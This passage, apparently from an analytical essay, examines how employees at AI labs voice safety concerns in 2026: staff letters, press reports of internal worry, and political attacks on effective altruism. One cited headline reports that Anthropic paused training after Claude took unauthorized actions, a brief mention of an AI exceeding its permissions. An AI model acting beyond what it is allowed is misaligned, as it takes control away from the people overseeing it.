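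Accelerationists inside the labs seemed to be losing the public argument in 2026. Altman, whom Axios describes as a leading proponent of acceleration, began to talk about the "need" for slower development. But Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and that both had settled on the milder word "pacing". Competition can therefore give accelerationists much of the progress they want even if they lose the argument about language.

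### Do colleagues treat insiders as members?

People take criticism better from members of their own group, but formally belonging to a lab isn't always enough. Toner and McCauley were directors of OpenAI but didn't work there, and in their letter the staff treated them much like outsiders who had damaged the company. Hubinger, by contrast, kept his job at Anthropic after publicly agreeing with Coxon. That is a little surprising, because experiments suggest that critics get a worse reception when they complain to outsiders. But Anthropic's leaders had been warning about the same danger for years and could hardly punish an employee for taking it seriously.

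Executives are easiest to persuade when employees ask for something the executives already want. The July signers made that kind of request, but some of their colleagues want much more. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and found that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the most powerful internal models. Some thought the companies should stop training new models entirely. Several said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared executives would put profit first.

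The companies didn't dismiss these complaints. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. But these answers to a reporter don't show whether the employees changed anyone's mind. Mills's sources chose to talk to a journalist, so they may be more worried or frustrated than most of the staff.

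### Do attacks weaken insiders or unite them?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 led some employees of rival labs to take Anthropic's side. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 160 Google employees and more than 40 OpenAI employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits on military AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had nearly 200,000 employees and OpenAI fewer than 10,000, so the signers made up less than 0.1% of Alphabet's workforce and about 0.4% of OpenAI's. Some signed anonymously, perhaps because they feared consequences at work. The letter is evidence that an attack can unite a few people at rival companies, but it can't show whether others became more cautious about speaking up.

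About nine times as many OpenAI employees signed the July statement as signed the earlier text. The increase doesn't show that the attacks united them, because the two texts contained different requests, OpenAI's management had endorsed the second, and the Hugging Face break-in happened in between.

The White House campaign against effective altruism began in September, so it can't explain the July statement or the summer pauses either. Two months into the campaign, Anthropic delayed its next model and proposed stricter laws, which suggests that the attacks didn't frighten its leaders into silence. The attacks may still have made it harder for individual employees to raise concerns. A manager who doesn't want to hear about a risk can now call the person who raises it an effective altruist, and a researcher who expects this may keep quiet. The attacks could also have the opposite effect, if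 researchers who never cared for the movement resent the government mocking their colleagues.

These cases give no direct evidence on which effect is larger. To find out, a lab could ask its safety staff, in confidence, how often they raise concerns and whether anyone acts on them. It could then compare staff who have ties to effective altruism with those who don't, before and after September, but this would require answers from before the campaign, which the lab may not have. Anthropic surveyed 130 employees in March 2026, but the result Quartz reports is about how much faster they worked with AI.
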